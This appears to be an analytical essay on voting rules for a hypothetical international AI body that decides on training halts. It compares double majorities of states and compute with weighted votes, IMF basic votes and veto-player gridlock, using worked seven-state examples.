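| B | 20% | 0.24 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| C | 10% | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| D and E | 5% each | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| F and G | 3% and 2% | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

A gains nothing from the higher quota, because it already had a veto, and it loses more than half of its power to initiate action. B gains the most. So in a negotiation over the compute quota, the state with the most compute has reason to want a low quota, and the state with the second most has reason to want a high one.

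According to Leech, John Maynard Keynes made a similar point during negotiations over the IMF's design, when the Americans, who then had 33% of the votes, wanted major decisions to require a four-fifths majority. Keynes objected that this would limit their power to get changes they wanted as much as it would increase their power to stop changes they didn't. The Americans insisted, partly because they did not trust the new institutions. The IMF now requires an 85% majority for its most important decisions. Leech finds that at this threshold every measure of every leading member's power is close to zero, except the American power to prevent action, which is total.

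Each additional veto player halves the upper limit on a body's power to act, meaning the share of possible yes-or-no voting patterns that pass a proposal. If m members have vetoes, all m must vote yes, which happens in only one pattern in 2ᵐ. With five veto players the limit is 1/32, or about 3%. The UN Security Council is close to this limit, at 2.6% if nobody abstains, because at least nine of its 15 members must vote yes, including all five permanent members, and only 848 of 32,768 patterns meet that rule. In the original Council of 11, where seven votes were needed, the figure was 2.8%. Coleman found that this Council was nearly immobilised and that enlarging it reduced its power to act still further.

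### Example 2: no state with a veto

In Example 2, A holds 30% of the compute, B 25%, C 20%, D 10%, and E, F and G 5% each. A proposal again needs more than half of the compute and at least four states.

No state can block alone, because none holds half of the compute. Two states can block together if they hold at least 50%, because the other five then can't reach a majority. A and B can do this with 55%, and A and C can with exactly 50%. B and C hold only 45%, so they need a third state, and any of the four smallest is enough. A group with fewer than two of the three largest states needs four members to block.

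To count the patterns that pass, it helps to ask how many of the three largest states vote yes:

- If all three do, they need at least one of the four smaller states to make up the numbers. There are 15 ways to get one or more.
- If exactly two do, they need at least two of the smaller states, which always bring enough compute as well. There are 11 ways to get two or more, and three possible pairs, so 33 patterns pass.
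- If only A does, it needs all four smaller states, which bring the total to 55%. That is one pattern.
- If only B does, even all four smaller states bring the total to just 50%, so nothing passes. C alone has less.

In total 49 patterns pass, and the power to act is 0.38. Compute alone would pass 60 and states alone 64.

| Member | Compute | Power to prevent, compute only | Power to prevent, states only | Power to prevent, both |
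|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| B | 25% | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| C | 20% | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| D | 10% | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| E, F and G | 5% each | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

B and C have equal power despite their different shares, and D has no more power than E, which has half as much compute. Napel (2017) gives a simpler example in *Voting Power*. If three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and a majority decides, any two of them can pass a proposal, so all three are equally powerful. A small change in compute shares can therefore leave each member's power unchanged or alter it substantially. If C had 19% and D had 11%, A and C could no longer block together, because the others would hold 51%.

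B and C can also block action more easily under the double majority than under either tally alone. A and the smaller states have blocking scores between the ones they have under each tally alone.

*Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues, 2018) suggests tracing each member's power by sorting the winning coalitions it could bring down according to whether its departure would defeat the state tally, the compute tally or both. In Example 2, A could bring down 27 coalitions, 11 by defeating only the compute tally, one by defeating only the state tally and 15 by defeating both. E could bring down 11, eight by defeating only the state tally, one by defeating only the compute tally and two by defeating both. A's power therefore comes almost entirely through compute, and E's through its vote as a state.

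Published estimates of real compute shares are much closer to Example 1. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share at about 75%. Compute shares in a body without the United States might be closer to Example 2.

### Why the two tallies tend to agree

As in the four-state body of W, X, Y and Z, multiplying the separate chances of passing each tally understates the chance of passing both. It gives 0.25 instead of 0.33 in Example 1, and 0.23 instead of 0.38 in Example 2. If the states vote independently, multiplying never overstates the chance. This follows from Harris' inequality, which *On the Correlation of Increasing Families* (Kalai, Keller and Mossel, 2015) gives for any two rules under which an extra yes vote never hurts a proposal.

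The proof gradually replaces votes with random ones and shows that this can only weaken the link between the two results. A version for seven states needs no advanced mathematics. It starts with the real arrangement, in which each state votes once and both tallies use that vote. One state, D, then gets a separate coin flip for the compute tally, while the state tally keeps D's original vote. All the other votes stay fixed.

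If D's vote cannot change the result of one of the tallies, giving D a separate vote in each tally does not affect the chance of passing both. If D's vote decides both tallies, the chance falls from one half to one quarter, because D now has to vote yes twice instead of once. Splitting D's vote therefore never raises the chance of passing both, and the same is true when the other states' votes are split in turn. Once every vote is split, the tallies are independent and the chance of passing both is the product of the separate chances, so the original chance was at least that high.

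The same argument gives the exact gap in Example 1. A's vote alone always decides the compute tally. It decides the state tally when the other six states split three against three, which happens in 20 of 64 patterns. Making A's votes in the two tallies independent therefore lowers the probability of passage by a quarter of 20/64, or about 0.08, from 0.33 to 0.25.

*A strong FKG inequality for multiple events* (2023) states the result for independent voters with different chances of voting yes, so the votes don't have to be fair coin flips. Kalai and colleagues also describe a 1996 theorem by Michel Talagrand, under which the link between the two results must be stronger when the same voters are influential in both. What they call influence is the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. The two examples fit this theorem. In Example 1, only A has any influence in both tallies, and the true chance is 0.08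 above the product. In Example 2, all seven states do, and the true chance is 0.15 above the product.

Miller, in *A Priori Voting Power When One Vote Counts in Two Ways*, studies plans to reform the US Electoral College in which a single ballot would count both in the voter's district or state and in a larger total. The American jurist Banzhaf had mistakenly treated this ballot as two votes, calculating a voter's power through each count separately and adding the results. Miller found that this method gave the average voter more power than a direct national election would, which Felsenthal and Machover had proved impossible.

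To get a better figure, Miller simulated 1.2 million random elections with 100,035 voters in 45 equal districts. Each district had one electoral vote, and the winner of the overall vote received six more. The chance that one voter would decide the election was about 0.0025, slightly less than in a direct election. If voters had cast two separate votes, the chance would have been 0.0029.

Using one ballot for both counts also made them agree more often. In a sample of 30,000 elections, the candidate with the most votes overall failed to win the most districts about 20% of the time, compared with 50% when the counts used separate votes. In Example 2, the state and compute tallies also disagree about 20% of the time, in 26 of the 128 patterns. Treating the tallies as independent would make an AI body look more prone to deadlock than it is. The same error has a different effect in Miller's plans,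 which add the two counts together instead of requiring a majority in both.

### What the coin flips leave out

The rules for who can block, including the quota rule for vetoes, hold however states vote. The power to act and the other indices depend on the assumption that each state votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no.

If the evidence of danger were strong enough that each state had a 90% chance of supporting a halt, the halt in Example 1 would pass about 90% of the time, and nearly all failures would be due to A's opposition. If each state had a 10% chance, it would pass about 0.2% of the time. Both figures are far from the power to act of 0.33. The chance of passing also depends on whose company is affected. If A had a 10% chance of agreeing to halt its own developer and each other state had a 50% chance of agreeing, the halt would pass about 7% of the time.

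Felsenthal and Machover accept that the coin-flip model does not describe how real governments vote. They defend it as a way to judge the voting rule apart from the diplomatic skill, interests and political pressure of particular members. They also argue that a body's future issues and members' preferences are hard to predict over the long term, so equal chances of a yes or no vote are the best available estimate. Coleman similarly held that the analysis cannot predict behaviour but can help in making predictions.

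The case for ignoring how members are likely to vote is weaker for an AI body than for the EU Council, which Felsenthal and Machover had in mind. The Council votes on many subjects, from fishing to banking, and a state that loses one vote may win the next. An AI body would vote on a few questions repeatedly, and its drafters could often guess how members would vote. States that host leading developers would probably oppose halts more often than other states. For a particular AI body, estimates of how each member would vote on each kind of decision would be more useful than voting-power indices, although anyone who made them would have to defend the guesses.

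Napel points out that the model also excludes common biases and dependence between voters. Allies that always vote together act as one member with their combined compute, so A and B in Example 2 would have a joint veto if they always voted together. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* examines a related assumption.

The standard measure of voting power treats all coalitions as equally able to form, whereas a 2026 paper weights them by how cohesive they are. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* goes further and rejects the indices altogether.

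The examples also leave out abstentions. In both, the quotas are shares of all the states and all the compute, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. If the treaty counted only the states that voted, A could no longer block a proposal in Example 1 by abstaining. The other six states hold 45% of the total compute, so B and D, with 25% between them, would have a majority of the compute counted. They would still need two more states to reach four of the six voting. To block the proposal, A would have to oppose it openly by voting no.

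## Could a single weighted vote do the same job?

Sometimes it can. In Example 1, state A holds 55% of the compute, and a proposal needs more than half of the compute and four of the seven states. The body could replace both tallies with one by giving A four votes and every other state one, with a quota of seven out of ten. A and any three others reach the quota. A and two others have only six votes, as do the six states without A. The same combinations of states can therefore pass a proposal under either rule.

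This works because the compute tally in Example 1 passes if A votes yes and fails otherwise. The same is true in a body of any size if one state can meet the compute quota alone and the others can't meet it without that state. If the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, as Abecassis and colleagues estimate, it would be in that position under a simple majority or a two-thirds quota. A body of 100 states that required a majority of compute and 51 states could get the same result by giving the US 50 votes and every other state one, with a quota of 100 out of 149.

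The two versions would no longer be equivalent if compute shares changed. If A's share fell to 45%, A would lose its veto under the double majority without any amendment, but would keep it under the fixed weights.

Voting rules that give the same results can also look different to the states that have to sign the treaty. O'Neill and Peleg (2000) make this point about the UN Security Council in *Reconciling Power and Equality in International Organizations*. The Council's rule gives the same results as seven votes for each of the five permanent members, one for each of the other ten, and a quota of 39 out of 45. They think governments would never accept the weighted version, because it implies that some nations matter several times as much as others.

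### A trade that no set of weights allows

No single weighted vote can reproduce Example 2, where the compute shares from A to G are 30%, 25%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 5% and 5%. You can see this from a trade between two coalitions that can each pass a proposal, in which the second gives C to the first in return for D and E.

| Coalition | Members | States | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, before the trade | A, B, D, E | 4 | 70% | passes |
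| Second, before the trade | B, C, F, G | 4 | 55% | passes |
| First, after the trade | A, B, C | 3 | 75% | fails |
| Second, after the trade | B, D, E, F, G | 5 | 50% | fails |

Suppose some weights and a quota reproduced the rule. Before the trade, each coalition would meet the quota, so their combined weight would be at least twice the quota. The trade only moves states between the coalitions, so their combined weight stays the same and at least one of them must still meet the quota. But both fail after the trade, so no such weights and quota exist.

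The mathematicians Alan Taylor and William Zwicker turned this argument into an exact test in 1992. They call a rule trade robust if no exchange of members among any number of winning coalitions can make them all lose. They proved that a rule is trade robust exactly when some choice of weights and a quota reproduces it.

The trade in Example 2 had to be uneven. If two winning coalitions swap one state for one state, each keeps the same number of states, and their compute shares still add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them still passes. Both can fail only if one coalition gives up a large state for several small ones, leaving it with too little compute and the other with too few states. A second tally is therefore most likely to matter when several states have substantial compute and none can meet the quota alone.

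The dimension of a voting rule is the smallest number of weighted votes that would give the same results if a proposal had to pass all of them. Example 1 has two tallies but a dimension of one, while Example 2 has a dimension of two. A plain double majority has a dimension of at most two, but extra clauses can raise it, as the blocking-minority clause does in the EU Council.

### Adding the two counts together

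A drafter who wants one tally could weight each state's vote by the average of its share of the membership and its share of the compute, and let a simple majority decide. In Example 1, each state is a seventh of the membership, so A would have 34.6% of the votes, B 17.1%, C 12.1%, D and E 9.6% each, F 8.6% and G 8.1%.

A and B can now pass a proposal by themselves with 51.8%. A can also pass one with any two of the other five states. Without A, a proposal needs B and at least four of those five. This is equivalent to giving A four votes, B two and everyone else one, with a quota of six out of 11.

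This blended rule passes 64 of the 128 possible voting patterns, including all 42 that pass under the double majority. In 16 of the other 22, A and one or two allies defeat a majority of the states. In the remaining six, five or six states defeat A. The blend therefore removes both guarantees of the double majority, A's veto and the ability of any four small states to stop A.

A blended vote lets a surplus in one count make up for a shortfall in the other. A proposal passes if its supporters' percentage of states and percentage of compute add up to more than 100. In Example 2, A, B and E could pass a proposal against the other four states, and C to G could pass one against A and B, which together hold 55% of the compute.

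A simple majority also can't give a state a veto without making it a dictator, unless the state holds exactly half the votes. A state with more than half can pass anything alone, and a state with less than half can be outvoted. Giving A a veto but not control requires a higher quota. With the blended weights and a two-thirds quota, A regains its veto because the other six hold only 65.4% of the votes.

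| Rule in Example 1 | Power to act | Power to prevent: A | Power to prevent: B | Power to prevent: C to G, each | Smallest blocking coalition without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only, simple majority | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| States only, four of seven | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | Any four states |
| Double majority | 0.33 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | Any four states |
| Blend, simple majority | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.13 | B and any four others |
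| Blend, two thirds | 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.25 | B and any two others |

The two-thirds blend is the closest of the single votes to the double majority, but it passes fewer proposals and makes B much more powerful. No quota would make the blend match the double majority exactly, because any quota low enough for A, D, F and G to pass a proposal would also let A, B and C pass one, and three states are too few for a double majority.

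With 50 members and a 75% American compute share, the blend would give the United States 38.5% of the votes. That would let it block a proposal alone under a two-thirds rule, but not under a simple majority. A state with no compute would have 1%, so it would take 34 such states to block a proposal under the two-thirds rule. If the body also required a majority of member states, 25 could block it.

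### Basic votes

The International Monetary Fund has used a blended weight since its founding. Each member received 250 "basic votes", plus one vote for each 100,000 units of its financial quota, the amount it pays in (not the share of votes needed to pass a proposal). According to Rapkin and Strand's *Reforming the IMF's Weighted Voting System* (2006), the founders wanted to acknowledge the equality of states and avoid making the Fund look like a private company.

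Basic votes started at about 11% of the total but fell to around 2% by the early 2000s, because financial quotas grew while each member's 250 basic votes did not. O'Neill and Peleg report that in the Inter-American Development Bank, the share of votes divided equally among members fell from 3% to 0.07%. Leech calculates that basic votes made up more than 20% of Mexico's votes in 1946 and less than 1% in 1999.

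The same formula would fail much faster if the growing part were compute. Suppose a treaty initially divided half of all votes equally and the rest by compute, then added one vote for each additional unit of compute. If counted compute doubled every year, the equal part would shrink to 11% of all votes after three years and 3% after five.

A treaty can prevent this by fixing the equal part as a percentage. The Asian Development Bank sets it at 20%, and the IMF's 2008 reform package would raise the number of basic votes and keep their ratio to the total constant. But the percentage still has to be large enough to matter. If basic votes made up 11.26% of the total in Example 1, as agreed for the IMF in 1944, A would still have 50.4% of the votes and be a dictator. An increase of just over one percentage point, to the 12.5% in a proposal by the former IMF director Vijay Kelkar, would cut A's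 share to 49.9% and end both its control and its veto.

O'Neill and Peleg object to basic votes partly for this reason. Small states want the equal part to be high, large states want it low, and no figure except perhaps 50% is a natural compromise. They also show that basic votes can hurt the members they are meant to help. For example, suppose five members have sizes in the proportions 3, 4, 4, 4 and 10, and the quota is 51 out of 100 votes.

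| Division of the 100 votes | Smallest member | Three middle members | Largest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| All by size | 12 | 16 each | 40 |
| 25 equally, 75 by size | 14 | 17 each | 35 |

When all votes are allocated by size, the smallest member can give a majority to either the largest member, for a total of 52 votes, or the three middle members, for a total of 60. After the change, the largest and smallest members have only 49 votes together, and the three middle members have 51 on their own. The smallest member no longer has any influence, even though it has two more votes than before.

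A minimum number of votes can also backfire by giving the largest member more power. In another of their examples, four members have 1, 2, 2 and 6 votes, and a proposal needs 8. Raising the smallest member to 2 votes gives it some power, but it also gives the largest member three possible partners instead of two. The largest member therefore gains power, and the two middle members lose some.

O'Neill and Peleg admit that a small member is unlikely to lose all its power in a large organisation, because so many combinations of votes are possible. Smaller unexpected shifts in power do happen, though. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026) cites a 1980 analysis of an IMF reform under which 38 countries would lose voting weight but gain power on the Penrose–Banzhaf measure.

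For most IMF members, the bigger problem was that basic votes were few. Leech and Leech (2009), in *Reforming IMF and World Bank governance*, call them practically irrelevant to decisions, although they give poor countries some sense of taking part. Other changes to the voting formula can also outweigh an increase in basic votes. Chowla, Oatham and Wren (2007), in *Bridging the democratic deficit*, calculated that tripling basic votes would raise Africa's share of the vote from 5.6% to 6.4%, but that the share would fall to 3.4% or 4.1% if the IMF also adopted either of two new quota formulas based mainly on national income.

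### Changing the quota instead

Another way to correct a single weighted vote is to change the share of votes needed to pass a decision while keeping the weights the same. In 1999 the United States had 17.6% of the votes on the IMF's Board of Governors, where every member country has a seat. Leech found that the United States had 25.4% of the voting power under a simple majority, measured as its share of the cases in which one member's vote is decisive. Under the 85% quota for major decisions, its share of the voting power was 3.6%, almost the same as Japan's.

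High quotas make power more equal but greatly reduce the body's ability to act. On Leech's figures, the power to act is 50% under a simple majority, 3% at a quota of 70% and about one in 80,000 at 85%. Leech recommends simple majorities for all decisions. The US would then lose its formal veto, but its power to prevent action would still be 0.76, compared with 0.17 for Japan.

Leech also calculated how many votes each country would need for its share of power to equal its present share of the votes. The US would need 14% of the votes under a simple majority and almost 70% under an 85% majority. A treaty that uses one set of weights for both ordinary and major decisions therefore can't give members the intended share of power over both.

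Petróczy looks for the best quota instead, using the IMF's current weights for its 191 members. The United States has 16.5% of the votes but 23.3% of the power under a simple majority. At a quota of 58% its power falls to 16.9%, and the overall gap between votes and power is smallest at 58% or 59%, depending on the measure. Raising the quota also lowers the IMF's power to act, from about 0.50 to 0.26 at 58% and 0.23 at 59%.

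This method assumes the weights are right. With a 58% threshold, a country with 0.04% of the votes, such as Djibouti, has about 0.04% of the power. That may be the intended result for the IMF, where the governments that pay the most expect the most votes. But if small members of an AI body objected to votes weighted by compute, matching their power more precisely to their compute would not satisfy them.

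### Count and account

O'Neill and Peleg prefer to keep the two considerations separate. Their rule, "voting by count and account", is the double majority of Examples 1 and 2, with both quotas set at more than half. The count is the number of supporters, and the account is the sum of their weights. The weights are based on an objective quantity agreed in advance, such as contributions, population or use of the organisation's resources.

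The example comes from a ruling by Menahem Mendel Krochmal, a seventeenth-century rabbi in the Moravian town of Kremsier. Forty of the 45 congregation members voted for one candidate for shamash, or synagogue attendant. The other five were a rich man, his two sons and his two sons-in-law, who together paid 60% of the tithes. By local custom a candidate needed a majority of both people and money, so the five could block the appointment.

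The forty asked Krochmal to set the rule aside as unfair and unworkable. He upheld it, partly because he thought those who would pay more for the shamash deserved more say. But he noted that part of the salary would come from a fund to which everyone contributed per head. With that money counted, the forty also had a majority of the contributions, and their candidate got the job. The outcome depended on which contributions were counted, and an AI body could expect similar arguments about which computers to count.

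O'Neill and Peleg give three arguments for the rule. The first is that it would be easy to negotiate, because half is the obvious quota and a critic would struggle to justify any other number. But the organisations they list as using similar rules all set at least one quota higher. O'Neill and Peleg think this was meant to make certain motions harder to pass, whereas they want their rule to cover ordinary business. An AI body's founders might also want to make some motions harder to pass, at least for decisions such as lifting a halt.

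Their second argument is that the double majority never has the perverse effects that basic votes can have. They cite a theorem by Peleg that a double majority always distributes power at least as equally as a vote by account alone, and always favours large members at least as much as a vote by count alone. The theorem measures power with the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the probability that a member's arrival makes a coalition win when members join one at a time in random order. In Example 1, A's index is 1 if only compute counts, 4/7 under the double majority and 1/7 if only states count.

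The third argument, a symbolic one, is that a state's contribution and its sovereignty are different kinds of importance, and one number can't express both. Some diplomats may find this too abstract to be worth fighting over. A more practical reason to keep the counts separate is that adding them lets a large enough surplus of compute outweigh the objections of most states.

O'Neill and Peleg also say that, in calculations and tests on UN votes, the rule is only slightly more conservative than a simple majority of members. This result depends heavily on the votes used. UN resolutions often pass by wide margins, and a proposal with overwhelming support usually passes both tallies. In Examples 1 and 2, where votes are random and compute is concentrated, the second tally cuts the power to act by roughly a quarter to a third.

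### The proposals for the IMF

Rapkin and Strand wanted the IMF to adopt count and account. The account would depend only on national income, and the Fund could abolish basic votes because the count would already recognise equality between states. The change would extend an existing practice, since amending the Articles of Agreement, the IMF's founding treaty, takes the approval of three fifths of the members with 85% of the votes.

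Their other reason was that a member's financial quota determined what it paid in, how much it could borrow and how many votes it had, so each attempt to give poor countries more votes distorted contributions and borrowing limits. An AI treaty could run into the same problem if a state's declared compute determined its votes, its fees and the inspections it had to accept. States would have a reason to declare a high figure to gain votes and a low one to reduce fees and inspections.

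The case for change was clearest in ordinary decisions. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, held about 45% of the votes. According to the Global Economic Governance Programme (2005) at Oxford, to pass a decision they needed only one more director on the Executive Board, which runs the Fund day to day, so about ten countries could decide for everyone. With a second majority, the G7 would have to win over many more members, and the African groups, which have few votes but many states, would become attractive allies.

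Chowla and colleagues, writing for the One World Trust and the Bretton Woods Project, two campaigning organisations in Britain, worked out a detailed version. Both quotas would always be equal, at more than 50%, 70% or 85% depending on the decision. They use the interest that the Fund pays its creditors as an example, because changing it takes 70% of the votes. If the rich countries wanted to raise it, the 48 largest members outside the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, would all have to vote no to stop them. If Saudi Arabia or China defected, the rest would fail. Under the proposed rule, any 60 of the 184 members could block the increase. (In fact 56 would be enough.)

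Requiring 85% of both votes and members is simple but hard to defend. Any 28 of the 184 members could then block a major decision. With today's 191 members it would take 29, and on the weights that Petróczy lists, the 29 smallest have about 1% of the votes between them. The 85% vote quota was chosen to protect a single large member, and applying it to a count of states gives the same protection to a very small minority. That is one reason to set the two quotas differently, though Chowla and colleagues see none.

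Strand and Rapkin (2005), in *Voting Power Implications of a Double Majority Voting Procedure*, simulated the effect on the Executive Board and found that developing countries would gain voting power. For the Board of Governors, the estimate here uses Petróczy's weights for the 191 members and assumes that members vote at random and that vote totals follow a bell curve.

| Board of Governors | Votes by weight only | Weight and a majority of members |
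|---|---|---|
| Power to act | 0.50 | about 0.30 |
| Chance that the US vote is decisive | about 0.75 | about 0.40 |
| Chance that the vote of a member with 0.03% is decisive | about 0.001 | about 0.03 |

Under the double majority, the smallest members' chance of being decisive rises roughly thirtyfold, though it is still far below that of the United States. The power to act falls to about the level of a single weighted vote with a quota between 55% and 58%. Petróczy's 58% quota would therefore make decisions slightly harder to reach than the double majority does, without a comparable gain for the small members.

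Supporters disagreed about what developing countries would get from a double majority. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, argued that the large creditors would keep a veto while developing countries would gain "positive power" through the deals needed to assemble a majority of states. This is partly right, because the creditors need the small states' votes and those states can ask for something in return. But the small states cannot pass anything that the creditors oppose, so their influence depends on the creditors wanting something passed. In an AI body whose largest members were content with no decision, small states could have almost no influence.

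Rapkin and Strand also considered requiring separate majorities of developed and developing countries. The IMF would have to sort its members into two classes, and countries move between them. Chowla and colleagues note that few people in early 1997 would have thought of South Korea as a possible borrower, shortly before the Asian financial crisis made it one. Dividing states into those with and without large data centres would also need regular revision. Separate counts of all states and all compute avoid the need to classify states.

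### Counting states or counting board chairs

The idea won a prominent supporter in 2007, when Dominique Strauss-Kahn, the IMF's incoming managing director, accepted it. But it was unclear what the second majority would count. The Executive Board then had 24 directors. Some represented one country, and others represented groups of up to 24. Bretton Woods Project's *Double majority decision making at the IMF* warned that giving each director one vote in the second tally would change almost nothing. Its figures compare the options:

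| Group | Votes by financial quota | One vote per director | One vote per state, cast by directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 66% | 50% | 42% |
| Europe | 36% | 33.3% | 26.5% |
| United States and Canada | 21% | 8.3% | 7% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 4% | 8.3% | 24.9% |

If each director had one vote in the second tally, Europe would hold a third of those votes. The director from Rwanda, speaking for 24 African states, would have the same vote as the director from France. Chowla and colleagues add that the OECD's 30 members could hold up to 13 of the 24 chairs at once. Thirteen is a majority, so directors from rich countries could sometimes have met both quotas without any other director's support.

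Even in the count of states, the advanced economies' directors would cast 42% of the votes, because many of them also represent poorer countries. The United States and Canada are two of 185 states, about 1%, but their directors would cast 7% of the state votes. A director can't split the group's votes when its members disagree. Rapkin and Strand wanted to allow split votes, and they note that the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development already does, although its directors rarely use the option. An AI body with a small council would need to allow them too if its second tally were meant to reflect what individual governments want.

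The IMF has not adopted either version. According to Rapkin and Strand, the World Bank considered the idea in 2003 but doubted that it would find broad support. In 2009 the Center for Global Development suggested using a double majority first to elect the heads of the two institutions. The Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020) still listed the double majority among the reforms campaigners had demanded. The Atlantic Council has called it a more pragmatic goal than fully democratising the two institutions.

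The largest obstacle is the amendment rule. Rapkin and Strand point out that introducing a double majority would itself require one, including 85% of the votes, and that the United States, which could veto it, opposed nearly every reform they discussed. O'Neill and Peleg conclude that it is easier to agree on a rule when founding an organisation than to change one later. They cite a German proposal to count population in the EU Council, which France resisted because the two countries then had equal votes. The founders of an AI body would not have to take a veto away from anyone, but they would need to settle the rule before its members grew used to another.

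## How much harder does a second majority make it to change policy?

Adding a second majority lowers the power to act, but that measure treats votes as random. Governments vote for what they want, so how much harder it becomes to change policy depends on how far apart the two majorities' preferred policies are. If a majority of states and the governments holding a majority of compute want the same policy, requiring both majorities makes change no harder. If they want very different policies, it can be impossible to change any existing policy that lies between the two.

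### The policies that could replace the current one

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) sets out a theory for comparing countries with very different institutions by how easily their veto players, individual or collective, can agree to change policy.

Tsebelis defines the winset as the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the current one. If it is empty, policy cannot change, and if it is small, only small changes are possible. An additional veto player can shrink the winset but never enlarge it. The winset also shrinks as veto players move further apart.

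A divided group is easier to move than a united one, because it has several possible majorities and a proposer needs only one. Tsebelis uses a result from voting theory to bound how far a majority can move a policy with more than one dimension, such as one that sets both a compute limit and the intrusiveness of inspections. Every group that votes by majority has a central region of radius r, called the yolk. If the current policy is a distance d from the yolk's centre, no policy further than d + 2r from the centre can win a majority against it. A single person has a yolk of radius zero, and the yolk usually shrinks as a group grows, so a large assembly behaves much like one person at its centre.

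Adding a veto player makes policy no harder to change if its preferred policy lies among those of the existing veto players. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) gives this as an extension of Tsebelis's 1995 absorption rule, which counted two chambers with the same political composition as one. Suppose each veto player prefers whichever policy is closer to its own preferred policy, and all the existing veto players prefer a new policy to the current one. The positions closer to the new policy all lie on one side of a straight line halfway between the two policies. The existing veto players are all on that side, and so is everything between them, so an additional veto player located there would also vote yes.

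### Two ways to count veto players

Under a double majority, a count of veto players can include either the individual states that can block a proposal alone or the majorities it must win, which are collective veto players. In Example 2, where A holds 30% of the compute, no state can block alone, so there are no individual veto players. There are two collective ones, because a proposal needs both a majority of states and a majority of compute.

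In Example 1, A holds 55% of the compute and is the only member with a veto. A proposal must still pass two tallies, but it passes the compute tally exactly when A votes for it. The body therefore has one individual veto player, A, and one collective veto player, the majority of states.

The same seven states vote in both tallies, but their weights differ, so the two majorities can favor different policies. Merging the tallies because they share voters would be a loose reading of the 1995 absorption rule. However, Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) treats the EU Council, which then needed three majorities, as one actor with a complicated rule. Counting one actor or several gives the same winset if every majority is included.

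The number of veto players can also rise without any change to the treaty. If the same majority always forms, Tsebelis counts each of its members as a veto player, instead of the group. For example, if A, B, C and D were the only states ever willing to agree, each could block any decision, because a state majority needs all four.

### Seven states and one scale

Suppose the states in Example 1 must choose how strict a halt rule should be, from 1 (almost no training run ever has to stop) to 7 (every large run has to stop). Each state votes for whichever option is closer to its preferred level. A proposal passes if at least four of the seven states vote for it and those states hold more than half of the compute.

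| State | G | B | F | D | E | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Compute | 2% | 20% | 3% | 5% | 5% | 55% | 10% |

If the body counted only states, the rule would settle at 4, the position of the median state, D. D, E, A and C would vote to raise any laxer rule to 4, and G, B, F and D would vote to lower any stricter rule to 4. If the body counted only compute, A would decide and the rule would settle at 6.

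When a proposal needs both majorities, nobody can change a rule from 4 to 6, a range called the gridlock interval. If the current rule is 5, A blocks relaxing it, while G, B, F and D vote against tightening it. *Towards a theory of bicameralism* (Grofman, Brunell and Feld, 2012) gives the general result for two chambers that decide by simple majority. No proposal can defeat a policy between the chambers' medians, because a move in either direction loses in at least one chamber.

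Raising the state quota to five of seven widens the interval to 3–6. Tightening a rule set at 3 would now need five states, but only D, E, A and C want a stricter one. A's veto still sets the upper end.

| Rule | Levels that nobody can change |
|---|---|
| Four of seven states | 4 |
| More than half of the compute | 6 |
| Four of seven states and more than half of the compute | 4 to 6 |
| Five of seven states | 3 to 5 |
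| Five of seven states and more than half of the compute | 3 to 6 |
| Four of seven states and at least 85% of the compute | 2 to 6 |
| All seven states | 1 to 7 |

Under each tally alone, voters cannot change levels within a certain range, which may be a single point. Under a double majority, the gridlock interval runs from the lowest point in either range to the highest point in either. The 85% quota gives B a veto, which extends the interval down to 2.

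A state that votes against everything can have the same effect as a higher quota. Suppose C, which wants every large run to stop, refuses on principle to vote for any rule that lets some continue. Tightening the rule then requires votes from four of the other six states, and the interval is again 3–6. Tsebelis makes the same argument about parties that reject a country's whole political system.

### Who proposes, and from where

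When the current rule lies outside the gridlock interval, change is possible, and the result depends on who writes the proposal. If the current rule is 3, both majorities prefer any level between 3 and 5 to it. If A can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will propose a level just under 5, which D barely prefers to 3. If D makes the offer, it will propose 4.

So far A has wanted a strict rule, but a state with most of the compute probably hosts leading developers and may want a lax one. If A and B swapped preferences, so that A wanted 2, the interval would be 2–4. If the current rule were level 1, with almost no restrictions, the body could not adopt a rule of 3 or stricter, because A would rather keep the current rule. If only a majority of states were required, the body would settle on 4.

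The real strictness of a rule can also change without a vote. Suppose A wants 6 again and the body adopts a compute limit equivalent to 6, but better algorithms make that limit less effective. While its real strictness falls from 6 to 4, nobody can restore it. Once it reaches 3.5, a majority of states will agree to tighten the limit, but only to just under 4.5, because D prefers 3.5 to anything stricter than that.

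Tsebelis notes that veto players compare a proposal with what happens if it fails, which may be worse than the policy they had before. Drafters could therefore make the compute limit tighten on a schedule unless both majorities voted against the tightening. A double majority would then protect the schedule instead of a limit that weakens over time.

### When the second majority costs nothing

If A and D exchanged preferences, so that A wanted 4, both tallies would settle at 4. In a choice between two rules, the states that prefer the stricter one are always at the strict end of the scale, and those that prefer the laxer one are at the lax end. Any group of four at one end must include the middle state of the seven, which is now A. So any proposal with the support of four states has A's support, and any proposal A supports has the support of at least three other states. The two tallies pass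 the same proposals, so requiring both adds no gridlock.

Adding a compute majority can also make no difference under a higher quota. If a change needs the votes of five of the seven states, a rule between 3 and 5 already cannot be changed, so the compute majority has no further effect when A's preferred level is in that range.

The power to act in Example 1 still falls, because it doesn't depend on what the states want. Tsebelis and Geoffrey Garrett have criticised power indices for leaving out preferences.

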